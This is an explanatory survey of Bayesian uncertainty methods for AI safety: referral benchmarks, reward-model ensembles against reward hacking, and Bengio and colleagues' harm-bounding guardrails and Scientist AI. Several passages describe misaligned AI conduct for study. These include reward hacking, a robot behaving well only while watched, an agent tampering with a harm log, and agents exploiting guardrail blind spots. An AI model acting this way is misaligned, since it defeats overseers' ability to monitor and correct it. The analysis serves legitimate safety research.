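If braking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a turn exceeds 10%, the car brakes only when it receives the whole distribution. But suppose glare makes the perception stage overconfident, so that it gives the indicator only a 1% chance of being on. The chance of a turn is then 5.9%, and the car drives on even though every later stage has handled the uncertainty correctly.

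The intersection is a thought experiment, and McAllister and colleagues list several obstacles to building such a system. One open problem is how to represent the perception stage's epistemic uncertainty efficiently enough for real-time use. Uncertainty can also become too large to be useful, because within three to ten seconds the possible positions of other road users may cover the whole road. A car that minimised only collision risk would never move, so the researchers recommend judging each component by its effect on the whole journey, including crashes, comfort and efficiency.

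The car also has very little time to get help. If its sensors reach about 100 metres and it is travelling at 30 metres per second, it covers that distance in about 3.3 seconds. When its predictions are uncertain, its realistic option is to drive more cautiously, which requires a usable probability immediately.

### Referral in the Retina benchmark

Medical screening allows more time, so referral to an expert is practical. Band and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested referral on photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Experts had graded each image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The networks had to decide whether the disease was moderate or worse, the level at which international guidelines recommend seeing an ophthalmologist.

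The benchmark, called Retina, has two shifts:

- **Country Shift.** The networks train on 35,126 images from the United States, and the test set has 2,929 images from India. The Indian images come from different patients and equipment, and are noisier.
- **Severity Shift.** The networks train on 33,545 images with at most moderate disease, and the test set has 3,524 images of more advanced disease. Most signs of advanced disease are stronger versions of moderate ones, but some are new, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye.

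Band and colleagues ranked the test images by each network's total uncertainty, referred the most uncertain ones to an imaginary expert and scored the network on the rest. They repeated this for every possible referral rate. Referring images at random would, on average, leave accuracy on the remaining images unchanged.

Referral improved accuracy much more on the familiar US images than on the Indian images. When a single network referred the half of the US test images it was less certain about, its accuracy on the other half was 95.9%, compared with 88.6% on the full set. On the Indian images, the same procedure raised accuracy from 86.2% to 87.6%.

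The next table shows the share of each method's errors that went to the expert when half the images were referred, calculated from the published accuracies. Random referral would send 50% of the errors. The last column gives the total penalty for 1,000 Indian patients, counting 10 points for each remaining error and 1 point for each referral. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India | Errors caught, advanced disease | Cost, India |
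|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82% | 55% | 87% | 1,120 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86% | 55% | 98% | 1,095 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 87% | 52% | 98% | 1,100 |
| Deep ensemble | 86% | 70% | 80% | 880 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 81% | 75% | 77% | 895 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 81% | 76% | 76% | 815 |

Sending every Indian patient to the expert would cost 1,000. At these costs, a clinic would do better to switch off the single network or either dropout method than to rely on its uncertainty. Referring 70% of patients instead of half does not change this. The deep ensemble and the mean-field methods would save money, because many more of their errors were in the half of cases they were least certain about.

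A developer with only US data would probably have chosen the ensemble of dropout networks, because it was the most accurate method on US images at every reported referral rate. But on the Indian images, its uncertainty was barely better than chance at finding errors. Mean-field variational inference was less accurate than an ordinary network on US images but much better at finding its own errors on Indian ones. McAllister and colleagues had suggested dropout as a pragmatic way to make a driving system Bayesian, but its failure here shows that a convenient approximation may not work under shift.

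The ranking of the methods changed again under Severity Shift. Monte Carlo dropout recognised 86.4% of the advanced cases before any were referred. When half went to the expert, it recognised 99.5% of those it kept. A single network with ordinary training improved from 74.4% to 93.2%. After the same referral, the deep ensemble reached 89.8% and the ensemble of mean-field networks 87.4%, both below the single network. Bayesian averaging helped substantially under both shifts, but a different approximation provided the benefit each time.

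Band and colleagues interpret the Country Shift results more harshly than a reader of the table might. Their main measure is the diagnostic AUROC among the patients who are not referred. For a single network, it fell from 0.922 with no referral to 0.801 with half the patients referred and 0.554 with 70% referred. They conclude that, for most methods, referring patients by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random.

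Accuracy is less sensitive than AUROC to mistakes about a rare class. If nearly all the patients left after referral belong to one class, a few confident mistakes about the other can pull AUROC towards chance but barely affect accuracy. Mean-field variational inference improved on both measures when half the patients were referred, which makes its advantage on this shift more convincing.

AUROC, the usual measure of diagnostic quality, did not show these problems. Before referral, every method scored higher on the Indian images than on the US ones. Band and colleagues could not reliably detect the change of country from the networks' uncertainty either. When they used it to separate Indian from US images, the single network's AUROC was 0.376, worse than chance, because that network tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar Indian images.

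A method that detects unfamiliar images well may still miss its own errors. An ensemble using a variant of mean-field inference was the best at recognising advanced disease as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.797. But when half the advanced cases were referred to the expert, it classified only 58.0% of the rest correctly.

Band and colleagues repeated the Country Shift experiment, this time using 733 labelled Indian images to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. The networks still trained only on US images, but their accuracy and uncertainty estimates improved considerably. A clinic that can label a few hundred of its own images should therefore do so before it trusts a referral threshold.

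### Uncertainty about what people want

A system can also be uncertain about its goal. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards.

This training creates its own distribution shift. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, including unfamiliar ones that the reward model overrates. Researchers call exploiting these errors "reward hacking". *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. As the language model was trained against a smaller reward model, its gold score rose and then fell.

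One response is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two common rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which protects against a single faulty model but can be too conservative and hurt performance. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score.

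Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution over rewards with a less favourable one, but pays a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two. If β sets the size of the penalty, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

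Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward, and the approximation is exact for a normal distribution. A very large β gives the plain average. As β approaches zero, the adversary becomes unconstrained and the formula gives the lowest score.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −2. All ten give an ordinary answer a score of 1. The table shows the adjusted reward for the suspicious answer.

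| Rule | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| β = 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| β = 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| β = 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |
| Lowest score | −2.00 | – |

The plain average and the formula with β = 10 both rank the suspicious answer higher. With β = 1 or less, the formula ranks the ordinary answer higher. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty produces a reward far below any model's score, because the scores form two clusters and are far from normally distributed.

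Developers have to choose caution separately, because it does not follow from Bayesian averaging. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference reverses both minus signs in the exact formula, so that uncertainty raises the reward. With β = 1, the suspicious answer would then score 1.78, above its average of 1.20. A developer can therefore have a good posterior over rewards and still make the system favor the answers whose rewards are most uncertain.

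*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses one reward model, rather than an ensemble, to output a mean and a spread for each answer. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps a running list of recent outputs, estimates how uncertain each new reward is relative to that list, and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. This is meant to keep the language model to answers that the reward model can score reliably. One risk is that the list changes as the language model does, so answers that were unusual at the start of training may gradually become part of the standard of comparison.

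*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason even plain averaging can help. If the averaged reward model is close to the true reward on the answers the language model gave before this training, then improvements in the predicted reward carry over to the true reward, up to an error that depends on how close the two rewards are. The proof leaves a constant unspecified, and the guarantee would be weak if that constant were large.

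Averaging reduces only the errors that the reward models do not share. If the errors of five models are independent and equally large, averaging reduces their variance to 20% of the original. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, 60% of the variance remains, and even an unlimited number of such models would leave 50%.

Hahami and colleagues report that the conservative rules reduced reward hacking in earlier experiments. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that the benefit was clearest when the human labels were noisy, but that some failures remained even when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is therefore only a partial remedy for shared mistakes. If all ten reward models give a flattering but false answer a score of 2, the variance is zero and every rule in the table also gives it 2.

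Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues report that with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. They note that the worst-case rule can do worse than plain averaging when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar. They also warn that the usual training loss treats a preference people hold with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99% confidence, which makes the reward model less calibrated. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposed penalty.

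The evidence for using ensemble disagreement to choose which answers to show to people is discouraging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. Its own experiment also gave a negative result, although it used only three random seeds. In the Retina benchmark, by contrast, uncertainty did find errors on familiar images, but a method that finds likely mistakes may not find the examples that would teach the model most.

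### Hobbhahn's three objections

Marius Hobbhahn chose a PhD in Bayesian machine learning partly because he hoped it would help with AI safety, but after more than two years in the field he had become sceptical. In *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* (2023), he still sees possible uses, including OOD detection and distributions over reward functions, but raises three objections.

He argues that Bayesian deep learning tends to lag several years behind the leading systems, because many of its methods need too much computation or do not work with large models. Researchers have since narrowed this gap with posteriors over adapters, which they have tested on language models with up to 30 billion weights. For reward models, Hahami and colleagues point to a posterior over the last layer, which needs one forward pass and one multiplication by a square matrix. With 4,096 features, that multiplication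 takes about 17 million individual multiplications, which adds very little computation for a model with 7 billion weights. None of these methods represents uncertainty about the pretrained weights, so the objection still applies there.

Hobbhahn also expects advanced AI to be a messy patchwork of deep-learning modules. Even if each module were Bayesian, the whole system might not behave in a Bayesian way or inherit any guarantee. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors that each miss 10% of obstacles and report that rate correctly. If the decision stage treats their errors as independent, it calculates a 1% chance that both miss an obstacle. If fog makes both fail together, the true chance could be as high as 10%.

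McAllister and colleagues had proposed addressing this problem by making every component Bayesian and training them all together. The system could then learn that its detectors fail in the same conditions, provided the training data include those conditions. But the researchers also describe the build-up of errors from many approximations as an open research problem, so their proposal does not yet provide the guarantee that Hobbhahn finds missing.

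His most important objection is that Bayesian deep learning does not address what he considers the greatest long-run risks: deception and systems that acquire the wrong goal. He is especially concerned about a system that remains capable in a new environment but does not pursue its intended goal there. Such a system could predict the results of its actions accurately and with justified confidence, so an alarm triggered by uncertain predictions would not go off.

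Uncertainty about the reward can make a deployed system safer in some cases. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in buildings where every spill is on a red mat. "Clean up spills" and "clean red mats" then fit the training rewards equally well. In a building where the mats are clean and the spills are elsewhere, the two goals call for different actions. A robot whose posterior includes both goals could detect this conflict and ask what to do. This works only if the prior includes the intended goal and the robot uses the posterior to choose its actions.

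The posterior also describes what the developers might have wanted, which may differ from the goal the trained robot acquired. A robot that had learned to pursue clean mats could treat the developers' uncertainty as irrelevant, or behave well only while it expected them to be watching. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, is better suited to finding such goals. He sees Bayesian work as a hedge that would become more valuable if making deep-learning models larger stopped improving how well they generalise. He doubts that more than 1% of AI safety researchers should pursue it.

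## Can a Bayesian model bound the harm an AI agent might do?

Hobbhahn worried mainly about a capable system that confidently pursues the wrong goal. A safeguard could use a separate Bayesian model to estimate the harm from each action an agent proposes and block the risky ones, instead of relying on the agent's own uncertainty. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on that harm that holds without knowing which theory of the world is true.

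Suppose a cleaning robot proposes using a factory solvent in an office. Three theories about the solvent fit the evidence so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Irritant | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| Toxic | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 |

Bayesian model averaging multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of injury under that hypothesis, then adds up the products. Here the total is a 3.5% chance of injury, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would permit the solvent. But if the solvent is toxic, the true chance is 90%.

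Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote can overrule that member. The highest estimate of harm from any member would be a safe upper limit, but then one far-fetched theory could block every action. The guardrail therefore has to account for each theory's plausibility as well as the harm it predicts.

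### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier built this kind of caution into the agent itself. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and collects them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy π with the best worst-case value in that set:

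$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Here ν is a world-model, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the collected set, and *V* is the expected discounted reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for cleaning without an injury and almost 0 otherwise, while plain soap is certain to earn 0.5. With β = 0.95, the set contains Mild and Irritant, and the solvent's worst-case value is 0.80, so the robot uses the solvent. With β = 0.99, the set also includes Toxic, and the worst case falls to 0.10, so the robot chooses soap.

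Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it letting the mentor act tends to zero.

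They also prove that designers can make the agent very unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before. The event must belong to a class that the designers chose when they set up the world-models, but they need not describe the event itself. This is valuable because nobody can list every way a system might fail. However, the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing the event first, and it gives no protection against that event afterwards. It also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy each have positive prior probability. The calculations are intractable in general.

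### How an agent changes its own data

Bengio and colleagues build the caution into a separate guardrail that can check any agent's actions. They first consider independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another.

A learning agent does not produce i.i.d. data. If the robot learns that solvent cleans tiles well, it uses soap less often, and its later data contain little information about soap. The robot's learning has caused a distribution shift. The guardrail causes another, because nobody observes the result of a blocked action. A developer could obtain i.i.d. data by running one fixed policy many times and sampling from the recordings, but a deployed agent that keeps learning does not follow a fixed policy.

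Both main results make three assumptions:

- The set of theories is countable, so someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The true theory is in the set and has a positive prior probability.
- The guardrail has the exact posterior.

The i.i.d. result also requires that no two theories give the same distribution of observations. Harm is a yes/no event, and every theory must give a probability of harm for any proposed action. Developers need data about harm for those probabilities to be informative, and Bengio and colleagues leave finding a source of that data to future work.

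### Choosing a cautious but plausible theory

For i.i.d. data *D*, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

Here *x* is the proposed action and its context. In the example, Toxic has the largest product, 0.018. The guardrail therefore uses Toxic's 90% as its estimate and rejects the solvent, which it would have permitted if it had used the average.

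Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough i.i.d. observations, this estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. By that point, the true theory has the highest posterior and keeps it as more data arrive. The selected theory's product of posterior and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger, its harm probability must be at least as high.

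The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and before that point a higher estimate of risk can make the rule permit an action it had rejected. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of injury under Mild from 0.1% to 2.1%. Mild's product becomes 0.0189, the largest of the three, so the guardrail uses 2.1% and now permits the solvent, even though the average has risen to 5.3%, above the limit. The 2.1% estimate is correct if Mild is true, but if Toxic is true, the robot has not yet made enough observations for the theorem to apply.

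The general result allows the data to depend on the agent's earlier actions. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Its reciprocal is positive and does not increase on average, so it has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. If the prior is one third and δ is 5%, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below about 1.7%.

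The guardrail can therefore discard very improbable theories with little risk of discarding the true one. It ranks theories by posterior and keeps the *n*th if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

A Bayesian model can bound the probability that an action causes harm by taking the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α, the threshold for keeping a theory, is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this bound holds for all actions at all times.

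| α | Theories kept | Limit on harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | Mild, Irritant, Toxic | 90% | Reject |
| Above 0.02, up to 0.081 | Mild, Irritant | 20% | Reject |
| 0.082 or more | Mild | 0.1% | Permit |

If the three theories had equal priors, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability would require α below 0.0167, so the limit would be 90%. To permit the solvent, a developer would have to accept a guarantee that holds with less than 76% probability.

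Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With the same priors and δ = 5%, this bound is 108%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

The guardrail might also learn about harm from a record that the agent can alter. Suppose one theory predicts injuries and another predicts entries in the injury log. While the log is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the log is first wrong. If the theory about actual injuries also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

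### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten known features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward. Each reward also includes random noise. There are only 1,024 possible lists, so the computer can calculate the exact posterior. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, which puts earning reward in conflict with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

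One guardrail used the true harm probabilities, which a real guardrail would not know. It nearly eliminated explosions when the limit on the probability of harm was low, but explosions were common when the limit was 10%, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A guardrail that used the posterior average also prevented explosions at low limits and allowed many at higher ones.

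The general bound's performance depended on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average and sometimes did worse on both measures. The i.i.d. rule was about as restrictive as the general bound with a low α, although the game violates the rule's assumptions.

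The experiment measured rewards and explosions but not the share of harmless actions the guardrail blocked. A guardrail that rejects almost everything must block many fairly safe actions.

The general theorem offers protection only at the smallest, most restrictive values of α. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so α must be below 0.001 for any guarantee and below 0.00005 for one that holds with 95% probability. With larger values, the estimated harm still exceeded the true harm more often than the theorem required, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

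The game also favours the plain average, because the hidden list comes from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail uses as its prior. A prior that makes the true list improbable would test the bound better, because the average is most likely to mislead in that case.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail's estimates are of little use if the model that produces them has goals of its own. In 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal safety argument for its central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that networks trained on human text may imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human approval rewards answers for their effects on people.

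The Predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a manufacturer's website calls a solvent safe, the data record that the manufacturer made the claim. "The solvent is safe" is an unobserved variable that may help explain the claim, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence. This is meant to make the Predictor answer questions about the solvent itself rather than imitate what people write about it.

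Training uses a fixed dataset and must not reward the Predictor for anything its answers cause. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the network based on what happened after deployment. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, but any planning happens in separate code that people can audit.

That code uses the Predictor as a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. This is a relative measure, so raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million counts almost the same as raising it from 1% to 2%. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent verification and operational controls.

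### A bound on training a dangerous predictor

The earlier harm bounds assume an exact posterior, but training produces only an approximation, and its errors might happen to permit harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They group predictors with similar training loss into bands. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

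$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands cannot be higher.

The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky replies. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each error occurred independently in 1% of predictors, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).

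This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors within one network often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 underestimated the harm of flattery in every conversation, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and *R* would be at least 0.001.

The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Since training contains no signal about the effects of deployment, it should favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

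The table compares this work with the problems that the 2024 paper left open.

| Problem left open in 2024 | What the 2026 paper adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive caution | A comparison with the risk of staying silent | A limit on how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks |
| Computing the posterior | A network trained to approximate it | Proof that practical training gets close enough |
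| Finding a cautious theory | No search, since the guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimate | A limit on harm under the true theory |
| Theories too large to handle | A second model that proposes a few relevant statements | Tests of whether it finds the important ones |
| Defining harm in ordinary language | A posterior over possible meanings | Agreement on which harms to specify |
| Errors in the learned estimates | The bound *C* × *R* | Evidence that *C* and *R* are small |

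The paper makes the most progress on learned errors, since it addresses predictors that have not yet reached the exact posterior. It does not replace the earlier harm bounds, because an ideal Predictor would output the 3.5% average for the solvent, not the 90% from the most cautious plausible theory. The theorem also defines danger using the posterior's estimates, so a predictor could count as safe if the posterior gives too little probability to a real hazard.

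Bengio and colleagues must also assume that many acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 1% and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.05. If the effects add up, the chance of harm reaches 60%.

### Objections and replies

The harm bounds can fail if the set of theories considered doesn't include the true one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories that both describe it as biased. In a version with harm, an action causes harm half the time, but the only available theories put the chance at 40% or 60%. After 10,000 trials, there might typically be 100 more outcomes of one kind than the other, which would favour one theory by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If the data favour the 40% theory, the guardrail's limit is 40%, below the true 50%.

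One reply is to make the set of theories so broad that it must contain the true one. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class that includes every computable probabilistic model of the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allow causal models written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length. But a broader set has to divide its prior probability among more theories. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. α must then be even smaller, so the guardrail has to include theories with extremely low posteriors.

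Evidence can eliminate many of these theories. If each observation doubles the odds against an alarmist theory that started at even odds with the true one, about 105 observations are enough to exclude it at the 95% level. But another theory might match the true one on everything the robot has seen and differ only in predicting harm from an untried action. No amount of familiar data would count against that theory, just as data from one hospital could not determine the labels at the other in Young's example. The guardrail would keep blocking the action, so the robot would never get the evidence that could correct the mistake.

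Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing this overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. This could help with actions people already know to be safe. For a truly new solvent, the mentor would have to take the risk that the guardrail blocks.

Computing the posterior is another obstacle. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests training a network in advance to do the inference quickly. He argues that more computation could bring the network's estimates closer to the true posterior, and so tighten the safety bounds, even without more data.

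However, the bounds depend heavily on improbable theories, which approximations can easily miss. In the solvent example, ten random draws from the exact posterior would miss Toxic 82% of the time, and 100 draws would miss it 13% of the time. Without Toxic, the bound on harm would be at most 20%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

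An agent rewarded in training for actions that pass the guardrail's check may also learn to favour those whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Bayesian networks suggest that averaging over models would not prevent this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect the Predictor to resist commands hidden in text, because its data would record such a command only as something someone wrote. Their guarantee does not cover adversarial queries, however, and an agent could still search for harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe.
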